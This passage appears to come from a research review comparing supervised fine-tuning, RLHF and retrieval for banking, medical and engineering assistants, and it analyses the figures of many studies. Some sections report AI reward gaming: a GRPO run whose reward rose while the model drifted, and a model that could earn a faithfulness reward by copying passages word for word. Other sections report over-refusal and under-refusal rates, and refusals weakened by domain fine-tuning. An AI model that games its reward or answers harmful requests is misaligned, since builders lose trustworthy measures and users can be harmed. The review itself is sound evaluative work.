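The test set has 3,000 questions, and every rate in the table matches a whole number of answers out of 3,000. If the experts checked every answer, the SFT model hallucinated in 35 answers with plain retrieval and the GRPO model in 5. With graph retrieval, the counts were 14 and 4. The difference with plain retrieval is clear, but the one with graph retrieval is less certain, since two equally reliable models would differ by at least that much about 3% of the time. The GRPO model's lead over GPT-5.2 with graph retrieval, 4 against 7, could easily be due to chance.

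With plain retrieval, SFT raised accuracy but didn't reduce hallucination. This fits the argument that imitation provides no negative feedback. The link reward provides that feedback for fake links.

Graph retrieval raised the SFT model's accuracy by 0.60, whereas reinforcement learning with plain retrieval raised it by 0.35. But the GRPO model with plain retrieval made fewer hallucination errors than the SFT model with graph retrieval. A team whose main problem is incomplete or wrong answers should probably improve its retrieval first.

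However, the models differed in training data as well as training method. For the second 1,000 prompts, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label responses for use in the reward. The SFT model was not trained on this data, and a fairer test would have fine-tuned it on those responses too. The hallucination figures also don't separate invented links from other errors. If most of the 35 errors were invented links, a team could remove many of them by running the same link check on each answer before sending it. The live system filters out fabricated links this way, and the filter would work equally well with an SFT model.

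The assistant also remained poor at noticing missing information. Li and colleagues tested it on FaithEval, a general set of questions with faulty documents. On questions that the documents couldn't answer, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct responses from 44.6% for the original model to 53.4%. It raised the share from 63.8% to 84.6% when documents contradicted each other, and from 57.9% to 64.4% when they contained false facts that the model had to follow. The reward had no separate term for declining to answer, which may be why the model still failed nearly half of the unanswerable questions.

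### The live test

Tencent then ran a two-week test with customers, sending half the traffic to the new system. Likes rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, dislikes fell from 0.26% to 0.14%, and the rate of invented links fell from 0.0041% to 0.0003%. The first word of an answer took 3.1 seconds to appear, up from 2.5.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the old system used DeepSeek-V3 with plain retrieval and the new one used the GRPO model with graph retrieval. In another live test, which Li and colleagues present as evidence for graph retrieval, likes rose by the same amount and dislikes fell to 0.18%. If that test changed only the retrieval, graph retrieval accounts for all of the rise in likes and two thirds of the fall in dislikes. Customers' ratings may also miss much of what reinforcement learning improved.

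### Domain studies with a learned reward model

Savage and colleagues took their rejected answers from exam options, opposite labels and another model's summaries. Tencent relied on a judge model and a program. Neither study tests classic RLHF, which uses a reward model fitted to human preferences. Studies of classic RLHF are rare in medicine, which Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, attributes to the cost and ethical complications of collecting clinicians' preferences. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, illustrate RLHF in radiology with a project in which a language model, not radiologists, judged the reports.

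The Chinese medical model Zhongjing is an exception. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) further trained a general Chinese model with 13 billion parameters on medical text, then fine-tuned it on conversations between doctors and patients. Six annotators, all doctors or medical postgraduates, ranked 20,000 of its outputs, putting safety first, which included giving accurate facts and admitting ignorance. If all four candidate answers to a question were wrong, the team replaced them with a statement that the model didn't know. The team then used the rankings for RLHF.

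Yang and colleagues compared the model with and without this final RLHF stage. RLHF improved it on every measure, but the largest changes were in safety and answer length, and the gains in professionalism and fluency were small. The comparison is broadly sound because the two versions share all their earlier training and human experts judged safety. But the safety measure combines factual accuracy with refusal of harmful requests, and 200 of the test questions were deliberately provocative. The result therefore shows that classic RLHF can make a medical model safer, but not that it reduces factual errors. GPT-4 judged the other qualities and may have rated longer answers more highly.

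RLHF added a moderate amount of computing time. On four processors, SFT took 67 hours, training the reward model took 5 and reinforcement learning took 46. The annotators' work probably cost more than the added computing.

Bhujel's comparison was more precise, but its preference data was less realistic. Both versions started from Llama 3 8B, and one continued from SFT to reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. The preferred answer was always a real doctor's reply, and the rejected one came from a language model told to answer as a non-expert, with no clinician ranking the answers.

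| Test (500 cases each) | SFT | SFT then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about medical research | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Replies flagged for hallucination | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Replies flagged for harmful advice | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The last two rows come from simple automatic checks. The counts behind them are 11 replies against 4 and 1 against 6, so either difference could be due to chance. Bhujel also trained four pairs of models with added noise, to stop them memorising patients' details, and the differences were in the same direction. Over 2,000 replies from each group, hallucinations fell from 46 to 38 and cases of harmful advice rose from 5 to 10.

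The preference pairs may explain the harmful advice. The rejected answers were written under instructions to give brief, general guidance without a detailed diagnosis. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to score specific medical advice above cautious advice, whether or not the specific advice is right. This is a risk for any team that uses its experts' old replies as the preferred answers and a weak model's output as the rejected ones.

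A company's own preference data can also make a reward model worse. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a general assistant they built for more than 200 internal applications at T-Tech. On a test drawn from the company's own requests, SFT raised Qwen3-32B's score from 59.5 to 66.0. GRPO with a general-purpose reward model raised it further, to 70.7. When the researchers added in-house preference pairs to the reward model's training data, the score reached only 68.6 and the average answer grew from 286 to 362 tokens. The in-house pairs had probably trained the reward model to give longer answers higher scores.

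Other studies suggest that the SFT stage is hard to skip. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning improved Llama 3.1 8B on both medical knowledge and reasoning, but reinforcement learning without SFT gave the worst result. *Doctor-R1* (2025) trained a model to question patients. The base model averaged 25.1, and the SFT version averaged 29.5. Training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in classic RLHF, raised the average to 33.2, and GRPO scored higher.

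Reinforcement learning can also undo what SFT achieved. In one experiment in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), PPO lowered an SFT model's score on its own domain from 59.6 to 44.3. The study attributes the drop partly to forgetting and PPO's instability.

### Tasks that need negative examples

SFT seems to be enough when the rule is explicit, the input contains everything the rule needs, and there are few possible answers. The infection task met these conditions, and so does deciding whether a customer's message is about a mortgage or a credit card. Examples of wrong answers add little here because the right ones already define the rule.

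Negative examples seem most useful against a specific, plausible error that good demonstrations merely leave out, such as Tencent's invented links. Vahdati and colleagues describe another case, in which a model that writes radiology reports compared a scan with earlier scans it had never received. Radiologists' reports are full of such comparisons, so a model learns to make them during SFT. Researchers used DPO to suppress the habit while keeping the reports clinically accurate. An assistant trained on bank clerks' replies could learn to write "as we discussed last week" in the same way.

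Diagnosis and triage also improved with DPO, but these results are weaker evidence for the value of negative examples. The exam questions came with unusually informative wrong answers, and the results on the two-label triage task suggest that some of the gain came from making up for a poor SFT stage.

A team can also supply some negative cases through its choice of training questions. Tsymboi and colleagues trained a version of their model to call software tools, rewarding it for exactly matching the right action. The model learned to call a tool whenever it was in doubt. They fixed this without changing the reward, by adding requests for which no available tool was relevant. SFT data can include the same kind of case, as the banking team's refusal examples did.

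A team should check its demonstrations before concluding that a task needs reward-based training. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues first fine-tuned their customer-support agent on human operators' replies, rewritten to fit the evidence available to the agent. Only 55.2% of the agent's responses addressed what the customer needed, significantly fewer than for GPT-5.5, a stronger model. The operators had information that the agent lacked, and it may have been essential to solving the problem. The researchers then switched to demonstrations from the stronger model, aiming for answers that met the customer's need using only information available to the agent.

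## Reports on assistants built with grounding and supervised fine-tuning

Most teams that combine document search with SFT never also train a version with RLHF, so much of the evidence on choosing SFT over RLHF comes from reports on single systems. Four such reports cover a general chatbot from Google, a banking assistant, a health coach and an assistant for chip designers. Each trained system beat the untuned model on most of what its builders measured. But the evidence on abstention is weaker than the builders suggest, and no team compared its finished system with an RLHF version of the same model.

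### How Google trained LaMDA to check its claims

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. LaMDA drafts a reply, writes a search query about it, reads the results, and then either searches again or sends a revised reply to the user. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The search results didn't support this, so the final reply instead mentioned her work in Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a source.

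Crowdworkers wrote the training demonstrations by deciding which of the model's statements needed checking, running searches, and rewriting the statements to match the results. For example, if the model wrote that Rafael Nadal was 31 and the search showed he was 35, the worker's query and corrected sentence both became training targets. Google collected 40,000 dialogue turns this way.

The workers used the same search tool the model would use, which removed much of the hidden information that makes imitation risky. But they didn't look up claims they considered common sense, so a model that copies them may skip searches it needs.

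Google used human feedback in another way too. Workers rated replies for safety and for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting, and Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. When LaMDA answers a user, it writes several candidate replies, discards those with a predicted safety below a threshold, and sends the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

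This resembles the best-of-$n$ selection in WebGPT and GopherCite. Google also used the predicted ratings to pick 800,000 good dialogue turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model on them. Human ratings therefore shaped both the training data and the choice of replies, without any reinforcement learning.

### LaMDA's results

The table shows crowdworkers' ratings of the largest model. Groundedness is the number of replies whose factual claims are supported by a known source, divided by the number of replies that make factual claims. Informativeness is the same number of supported replies divided by the total number of replies. The safety test used conversations in which people had often tried to provoke a harmful reply.

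| Training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 88.0% |
| Plus training for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 94.6% |
| Plus training to search (LaMDA) | 73.2% | 62.3% | 95.2% |

Ten of the 15 points gained in groundedness came before the model could search. That stage combined fine-tuning with filtering and ranking, so the figures don't isolate SFT's contribution.

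Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made a factual claim. This share rose from 71% to 74% after the quality and safety training, and to 85% after the search training. The number of replies per hundred with an unsupported claim fell from 30 to 24, and then to 23. Learning to search mostly led LaMDA to state more facts. Nearly all of the additional facts had support, which is a real benefit, but a user would have met unsupported claims almost as often as before the search training.

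Fine-tuning mattered more to groundedness than model size did. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 64.6%, compared with 57.9% for the untuned model with 137 billion. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, less than 0.2% of the chip time used for pretraining.

LaMDA included a link in 65% of the replies whose claims needed one. Thoppilan and colleagues call this citation accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether the linked pages supported the claims. They give no figure for the model before fine-tuning.

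The researchers also tested LaMDA in two roles, one where it posed as Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain, and one where it recommended music. Neither role had its own fine-tuning. The researchers started each conversation with a few lines in character and did the same with the untuned model, then had crowdworkers rate about 600 turns in total.

| Role | Helpful replies: untuned / LaMDA | Replies in character: untuned / LaMDA |
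|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% / 65% | 85% / 91% |
| Music recommendation | 31% / 57% | 84% / 89% |

A few lines of dialogue were enough to give the untuned LaMDA model a role, but fine-tuning made its replies much more helpful. A reply counted as helpful only if it was correct and satisfied the user. Even so, about 30% of LaMDA's replies when playing Mount Everest contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source, and about 7% of its music replies had a broken link. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly said that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but two replies later it said that he had brought back moon rocks.

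Google's definition of safety for LaMDA would not suit a bank, because it lists financial advice about loans, banking and insurance as unsafe, and explaining loans is part of a bank assistant's job. LaMDA gave one user the price of Ford shares but refused to say whether to buy them. A bank could keep the fine-tuning method, but it would have to write its own rules and collect new ratings.

### The training data for FinRAG-12B

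Kasisto's banking assistant, FinRAG-12B, is closer to what a domain team would build today. Katerenchuk and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B-IT in two stages, using only demonstrations and no ratings of the model's own answers. They assembled 98,648 demonstrations (143 million tokens).

| Examples | Number | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public synthetic questions with documents and cited answers | 43,581 | 1 |
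| Questions generated from US company filings | 16,773 | 1 |
| Frequent customer questions matched with banking web pages | 20,499 | 2 |
| Banking questions with insufficient passages, answered "I don't know" | 17,795 | 2 |

For the public examples, the researchers had JudgeLM, a model trained to grade answers, remove any that scored below 5 out of 10. They built the examples from company filings in five steps:

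1. Split each filing into passages of 400 to 600 tokens.
2. Have a language model write questions about each passage at four levels of difficulty.
3. Rephrase the questions in the style of real customers, so that "What is the minimum credit score required for mortgage approval?" becomes "min credit score for mortgage".
4. Have a model answer each question from its passage, with citations, after telling it which passage holds the answer.
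5. Add three to seven distracting passages on similar topics.

Rephrasing cut the average question from about 20 words to 9, close to the average of 10 for real customers' questions. This is an easy way to avoid training an assistant on neat, complete questions that few people type.

Models tend to pay most attention to the start and end of a long input, so the researchers varied the position of the relevant passage. Their formula amounts to choosing a list length at random between a minimum and a maximum, then putting the relevant passage at a random position in that list. With lists of four to eight passages, the relevant passage is in each of the first four positions about 18% of the time. It is in the eighth only 2.5% of the time, because just one list in five is long enough to have an eighth position, and the passage then lands there one time in eight. Position is therefore still a clue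 to which passage is relevant, but a much weaker one than if the relevant passage always came first.

The refusal examples came from banking conversations. *Introducing KAI-GPTv4* lists a similar data mixture for one of Kasisto's products, including 18,000 examples that Kasisto synthesised to resemble its conversations. If these are the same refusal examples, they may be less varied than real customers' questions.

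### The share of unanswerable examples

The researchers tested proportions of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points. With too few, the model kept giving plausible answers without evidence, and with too many, it declined questions it could have answered from the passages. They found the best balance at 22%, and above 26% the model declined far too often. They don't publish scores for each proportion, so another team can't tell how much a small change would matter.

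The 17,795 refusals are 18% of the 98,648 examples, not 22%. They equal 22% of the number of other examples, so the researchers probably divided by the wrong total or meant a ratio. If a team made refusals 22% of its whole dataset, its ratio of refusals to other examples would be 28%, which is above the point where Katerenchuk and colleagues saw performance get worse, if they calculated the other settings in the same way.

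The order of training also affects the results. All the refusal examples were in the second stage, where they made up 46% of the examples. The researchers tested the effect of this order by training versions of the model on different parts of the data.

| Training data | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | Questions declined | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External data only | 5.72 | 76.1 | 0.4% | 0% |
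| Internal data only | 5.62 | 69.2 | 17.4% | 53% |
| Everything at once | 3.28 | 51.2 | 46.5% | 39% |
| External, then internal | 5.91 | 74.7 | 13.2% | 56% |

Fine-tuning on external data alone reduced the number of questions the original Gemma model declined from 11 to one out of 258. This is direct evidence that ordinary demonstrations can make a model less likely to decline, even when every demonstration includes documents. A team that fine-tunes only on answered questions may therefore make its assistant less safe while its answers appear to improve.

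Mixing the data did much more damage than either part did alone. The researchers say that the two kinds of data conflict, but they don't explain why shuffling them would be so harmful. Training on a shuffled mixture is normal practice, and the damage could come from unsuitable settings in one run. The result gives teams good reason to test the order of their data, but it is weak evidence that training in stages is always necessary.

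### FinRAG-12B on the banking test

The main test had 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, one or two of them relevant, and some questions had no answer in the passages. JudgeLM graded answer quality and GPT-4.1 graded citations.

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B, untuned | FinRAG-12B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (1–10) | 5.70 | 6.21 | 5.72 |
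| Citation quality (0–100) | 80.2 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Question-answering F1 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Questions declined | 4.3% | 12.0% | 20.2% |

Fine-tuning improved answer quality, as scored by JudgeLM, by half a point. JudgeLM had also helped to choose the training data, so some of the gain may come from learning the kind of answer that it scores highly.

The untuned model did better on citations and on F1. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute its citation score to its citing many passages, relevant or not. That is possible, but the judge was instructed to rate whether the citations were appropriate, which should have lowered the score for irrelevant ones. The F1 score covers only answerable questions, so it favours a model that rarely declines and gives no credit for declining when the passages are insufficient.

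The researchers describe FinRAG-12B's abstention rate of 12.0% as a balance between Gemma, which declined too rarely, and GPT-4.1, which declined too often. Whether that is true depends on how many questions were unanswerable, which the paper doesn't report, but its experiment on training order gives a minimum. The model trained on everything at once declined 120 questions, and 39% of those refusals were correct, so at least 47 of the 258 questions (18%) were unanswerable.

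FinRAG-12B declined 31 questions. Even if every refusal was correct, it answered at least 16 questions that it should have declined. Untuned Gemma declined 11 and answered at least 36 such questions. GPT-4.1 declined 52, which may be close to the right number, but the paper doesn't report how many of those refusals were correct.

The paper doesn't report this for the final model either. In the experiment on training order, the staged version declined 34 questions, 19 of them correctly and 15 that it could have answered. It also answered at least 28 that it should have declined. Its refusals were still much better targeted than chance, unlike those of R-Tuning when given documents. So the model learned something from SFT about when to abstain, but the paper's term, "calibrated refusal", overstates how well it learned this. If the search missed the fee schedule for our mortgage customer, the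 assistant would be more likely to answer than to say "I don't know".

The paper also claims that the refusal examples substantially reduced hallucination, but none of its tables gives a hallucination rate. The claim is based on the change in abstention.

FinRAG-12B had an F1 score of 0.284 on FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions about company filings, compared with 0.249 for untuned Gemma and 0.238 for GPT-4.1. The researchers present this as evidence that the model works on data other than their own. However, part of the model's training data came from the same kinds of filing, and all three scores are low.

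### Cost and use at a credit union

One training run took about 360 hours of processor time on eight graphics cards and cost $1,800 at $5 an hour. Trying 11 proportions of unanswerable examples would have cost nearly $20,000 if each needed a full run. Neither figure includes the work of building the data, but these are small amounts for a company with more than 40 institutional customers. The finished model costs about $0.001 per question to run, compared with $0.02 to $0.05 for GPT-4.1, and completes an answer in 0.57 seconds, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4.1.

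The researchers compared FinRAG-12B with the previous model at a large US credit union, using 3,297 customer questions from May to December 2025. Both models used the same search system and documents.

| Outcome | Previous model (1,044 questions) | FinRAG-12B (2,253 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Unresolved | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Satisfied customers | 59.5% | 62.9% |

The rise in resolved questions is too large to be chance, but the rise in satisfaction could be. Satisfaction was almost unchanged both among customers whose questions were resolved and among those whose questions were not. Overall satisfaction rose mainly because more questions were resolved.

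This is useful evidence that the new assistant was better in practice, but weak evidence about the effect of SFT, because the previous assistant was also a fine-tuned model, based on the older and smaller Mistral 7B. The gain could come from the newer starting model, the new training data or both. A question also counted as resolved if it didn't need a member of staff, so a customer who accepted a wrong fee and left would count as a success.

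### A health coach trained on synthetic answers

Haveri and Liga (2026), in *Adaptive Behavioral Alignment of RAG-Based Health Coaching Agent Through Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested what SFT adds when retrieval stays the same. They built two versions of a nutrition assistant at the University of Luxembourg, both based on Llama 3 8B Instruct and both searching the same 150 web pages from organisations such as the World Health Organization. They also fine-tuned one version on about 1,000 synthetic questions and answers, in which a language model had rewritten factual answers in the voice of a health coach. The rewritten answers had an encouraging tone, bullet points and a safety disclaimer, and the answers to requests for a diagnosis were refusals. Training needed only one GPU with 16 GB of memory.

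Six people rated answers to 38 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored answers to 380 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, using a standard set of measures called RAGAS.

| Measure | Retrieval only | Retrieval and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, people | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Helpfulness, people | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Safety, people | 4.12 | 4.53 |
| Coaching style, people | 4.44 | 4.81 |
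| Faithfulness, automatic | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Answer relevance, automatic | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Precision of retrieved passages, automatic | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Recall of retrieved passages, automatic | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A later table in the paper swaps the safety and style scores, but both rose by about 0.4 points in either version. The safety result is plausible because the original model tried to answer questions about symptoms of a stroke or heart attack, and the training data included refusals of such requests. Refusing these requests is a good example of a rule that demonstrations can teach, since the need to refuse is clear from the question itself.

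The rise in helpfulness is less reliable. In the first round, some raters gave low scores when the assistant said it didn't have enough information. Haveri and Liga considered this a mistake and told the raters so before they judged the fine-tuned version. The researchers acknowledge that the higher score reflects a change in the raters' instructions as well as in the model.

All six raters gave the fine-tuned model full marks for faithfulness on every question, but the automatic score was only 0.84. The researchers also say they kept revising the system until the answers they inspected contained no unsupported claims. If those included the test answers, the raters' perfect score isn't an independent result.

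Haveri and Liga give two reasons why relevance fell from 0.72 to 0.60. The fine-tuned model refused more of the dangerous questions, and RAGAS counts a refusal as irrelevant. The model also rephrased its sources, which they think RAGAS penalised because it relies on matching words. The first reason is convincing for dangerous questions, but the second is doubtful because, as the paper explains, a language model produced the scores. Scoring dangerous and ordinary questions separately would show whether relevance also fell on the ordinary ones.

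The automatic scores for the retrieved passages also rose, by 0.03 and 0.08, even though both versions used identical retrieval. The researchers credit the fine-tuned model with making better use of the passages, but a retrieval score shouldn't depend on the model that reads them. Noise in the automatic judge is a more likely explanation. If noise alone can move the scores by 0.08, the 0.05 gain in automatic faithfulness is very weak evidence that fine-tuning made the answers more faithful.

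In one small experiment in the paper, the researchers added invented facts to the document store, such as a description of the "Blue Bananas of Albania". The fine-tuned model refused to use these facts when they were written informally, but accepted them when they were rewritten in the style of a medical abstract. It had apparently learned to treat a formal style as a sign of reliability. A bank's assistant that did the same might ignore a correct but casually worded notice about a fee waiver and rely on last year's fee schedule because it looks official. The paper doesn't report how the untuned model handled the same text, so SFT may not be the cause.

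### ChipNeMo and fine-tuning on rated answers

The best version of Nvidia's assistant for chip designers used human ratings, so it is not simply another example of SFT with retrieval. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) first continued pretraining Llama 2 on about 24 billion tokens, mostly Nvidia's internal documents and code. They then compared ordinary SFT with a method called SteerLM.

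SteerLM, like LaMDA, uses human feedback without reinforcement learning. Its developers first train a model on human ratings to score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then add these scores to the input of every demonstration and run ordinary SFT. The assistant learns what good and poor answers look like, and a user can request an answer with high scores.

Evaluators rated answers to 88 engineering questions on a scale from 1 to 7. All the models below had retrieval.

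| Model | Extra pretraining on chip design | Later training | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | No | SteerLM, general data | 3.46 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | No | Meta's RLHF | 3.86 |
| GPT-4 | No | OpenAI's own | 4.52 |
| ChipNeMo 70B | Yes | SFT | 5.06 |
| ChipNeMo 70B | Yes | SteerLM, general and chip-design data | 5.26 |
| ChipNeMo 70B | Yes | SteerLM, general data | 5.68 |

In this table, the SFT model scored more than a point higher than the RLHF model, but most of the difference comes from extra pretraining on chip design, which the RLHF model did not have. SteerLM scored 3.46 without that pretraining, slightly below the RLHF model, and 5.68 with it. The ratings measure overall quality, not how often an answer made an unsupported claim.

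The chip-design demonstrations added little. Using retrieval, the SFT model scored 5.06 whether or not it had been trained on them, and they lowered SteerLM's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that their scoring model rated specialised answers badly because it had been trained only on general ones. Training on the demonstrations more than once made the SFT model repeat irrelevant answers from them. The demonstrations did help with writing scripts for Nvidia's own software, where the model needed to learn a format.

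Nvidia also tried its extra pretraining on the RLHF version of Llama 2, and the resulting model was useless for the intended tasks. Pretraining on large amounts of raw company text is therefore risky for a team that wants to keep a model's existing preference training.

### Builders who tried reinforcement learning as well

None of these four reports includes an RLHF version trained on the same domain questions. FinRAG-12B and the health coach also started from instruct models that had already been through preference training, so their results don't show how a model without it would perform. Haveri and Liga mention DPO only as future work, mainly to make answers shorter.

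*CLAP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company MatrixOrigin, shows why a builder might stop at SFT. The team trained models to extract facts from a manufacturer's documents, using five batches of data with 100 test questions each. On average, SFT raised the share of correctly identified evidence from 61.2% to 64.0%, but the overall score fell slightly on two of the five batches.

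They also ran GRPO on a related task, recommending what to do about problems such as a backlog of materials. Their data passed every check before training, but in all five runs the model drifted so far from its starting point that the team withheld it from use. In the run with the most drift, the reward rose from 0.49 to 0.65, so the run would have looked successful on reward alone. These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can easily go wrong for a small team, but not that it is a worse method, since the tasks were different and Tencent made GRPO work.

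In the same report, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to work with retrieved passages extracted the correct value for 85 of 100 questions when it had the passages. Without them, it got none right, though its output was always in the correct format. Fine-tuning had taught it how to present an answer, but it still needed the documents to find one. With retrieval, the untuned model got 83% of values right. SFT made a larger difference to how often the model identified the right document and page, which rose from 25% to 45%.

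*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a team that used both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The team generated questions and answers from an insurer's help pages and had a language model check them. It used the consistent pairs as training answers and turned the inconsistent ones into refusal examples. The paper attributes an 18.21% improvement in factuality over the baselines to this step. The team then added GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward for faithfulness. Because the model could earn that reward by copying passages word for word, the team also had to reward the way answers were expressed. Builders who use only SFT avoid this problem, but they have no direct penalty for unsupported claims.

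### Builders grading their own systems

In all of these reports, the people who built the system also chose the test, the measures and the comparison models. A builder can keep adjusting a system until it does well on the test, and has little reason to publish a version that failed. This doesn't make the results false, and several of the reports include unfavourable figures.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine search with language models, cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, contradicting their vendors' claims. The survey lists several causes, including retrieved passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. FinRAG-12B's refusal examples were meant to cover those conditions.

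A bank considering such an assistant can check this itself at modest cost. It needs real customer questions, a record of which ones its documents can answer, and staff who didn't build the system to judge the replies. The staff should count wrong answers, correct refusals and needless refusals separately.

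## Tests of safety and general ability after domain fine-tuning

An instruct model usually refuses harmful requests, in large part because of its developer's preference training. Further training on domain data with SFT alone can unintentionally weaken these refusals and damage general skills such as following instructions. In most tests with ordinary domain data, the loss of safety was modest, but it varied so much between models and datasets that a team can't predict it without testing.

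### Harmless data and weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning them on public datasets with no harmful content, such as Alpaca. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the replies. Both models became less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful on every example may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

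A later experiment fits the second explanation. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Its refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 81.0% for harmful requests and from 19.8% to 7.3% for harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates shrank by only two points. The model had mostly become more willing to answer both kinds of request, and was only slightly worse at distinguishing them.

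The same recipe had very different effects on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on the mathematics problems but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca.

Heimann and Jacob also found a way to reduce the damage within SFT. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, so the final answers to the mathematics problems received about 5% of the training weight and the worked solutions received the rest. When the researchers gave the two parts equal weight, Qwen refused 85.7% of harmful requests, which recovered about a third of the drop in its refusal rate. Its mathematics score hardly changed (67.4% compared with 68.4%). The researchers expect reweighting to help only where a short answer sits inside a long, predictable text, such as a fee in a bank's standard letter.

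### Small models in healthcare, law and finance

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tested three small instruct models on public datasets from healthcare, law and finance, which are closer to what a hospital or bank would train on than mathematics problems or Alpaca. The study's 216 runs covered every combination of three models, three fields, clean or altered training data, four training methods and three random seeds.

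Each model was tested in two ways before and after training. The first test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, scored by how much probability the model gives to the true options. The second was a set of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, scored by how many the model did not refuse. The table shows the results of plain SFT on clean data.

| Model | Field | TruthfulQA: before / after | Harmful requests not refused: before / after |
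|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Healthcare | 0.531 / 0.462 | 1.5% / 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Law | 0.531 / 0.523 | 1.5% / 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Finance | 0.531 / 0.475 | 1.5% / 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | 0.434 / 0.408 | 8.5% / 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 0.434 / 0.456 | 8.5% / 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 0.434 / 0.456 | 8.5% / 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | Healthcare | 0.374 / 0.367 | 100% / 97.0% |
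| TinyLlama 1B | Law | 0.374 / 0.370 | 100% / 99.8% |
| TinyLlama 1B | Finance | 0.374 / 0.355 | 100% / 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. For the other two models, the share of harmful requests not refused rose by 0.033 on average across clean and altered data, or about seven more requests out of 200. Gemma's rise after fine-tuning on healthcare data was much larger, from 3 requests to about 24. That data consisted of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and the scoring counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a failure, even an irrelevant one. Some of the 24 replies may therefore have been useless rather than dangerous.

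Changes in truthfulness depended more on the model than on the field. Training on the same finance data lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by about a tenth and raised Llama's by about a twentieth. A team that switches between these models cannot assume its earlier test results still apply.

The altered data made no consistent difference, but this is weak evidence about the danger of bad demonstrations because the alterations mostly added misleading statements to the questions and left the target answers correct. Only one of the finance datasets had some answers changed to wrong ones.

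### Adding safety examples

Paramkusham also tried three ways of protecting the models' refusals, and none reduced harmful replies from Gemma or Llama. All three used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred in each pair.

DPO on 5,000 of these pairs changed almost nothing because the training failed. The loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout, which is $-\log \sigma(0)$, its value when the model has not raised the preferred answer's probability any more than the rejected one's. The result is evidence that a team can run DPO without any effect, but it doesn't show whether a working version would have restored safety.

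Mixing the preferred answers into the SFT data raised the share of harmful requests not refused by a further 0.096 on average, and by 0.447 for Gemma in healthcare. This is probably because most of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies to ordinary questions, not refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on these answers alone, its failure rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. A team that wants to preserve refusals with SFT should therefore include refusals in the data, as Haveri and Liga did for their health coach.

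The third method took the weight changes learned from the preferred answers and added them to the finished domain model. It had little effect on refusals but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 0.038.

The random seed also had a large effect. Three Gemma models trained on the mixed finance data, identical except for the seed, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the harmful requests, so a team that trained only once could have obtained any of these results.

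### A scoring error caused by apostrophes

The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that training on legal text had destroyed Llama's safety and that the fine-tuned model had failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. The correct figure was 10.2%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" written with a straight apostrophe. The fine-tuned model often used a curly one, so the program counted most of its refusals as harmful replies.

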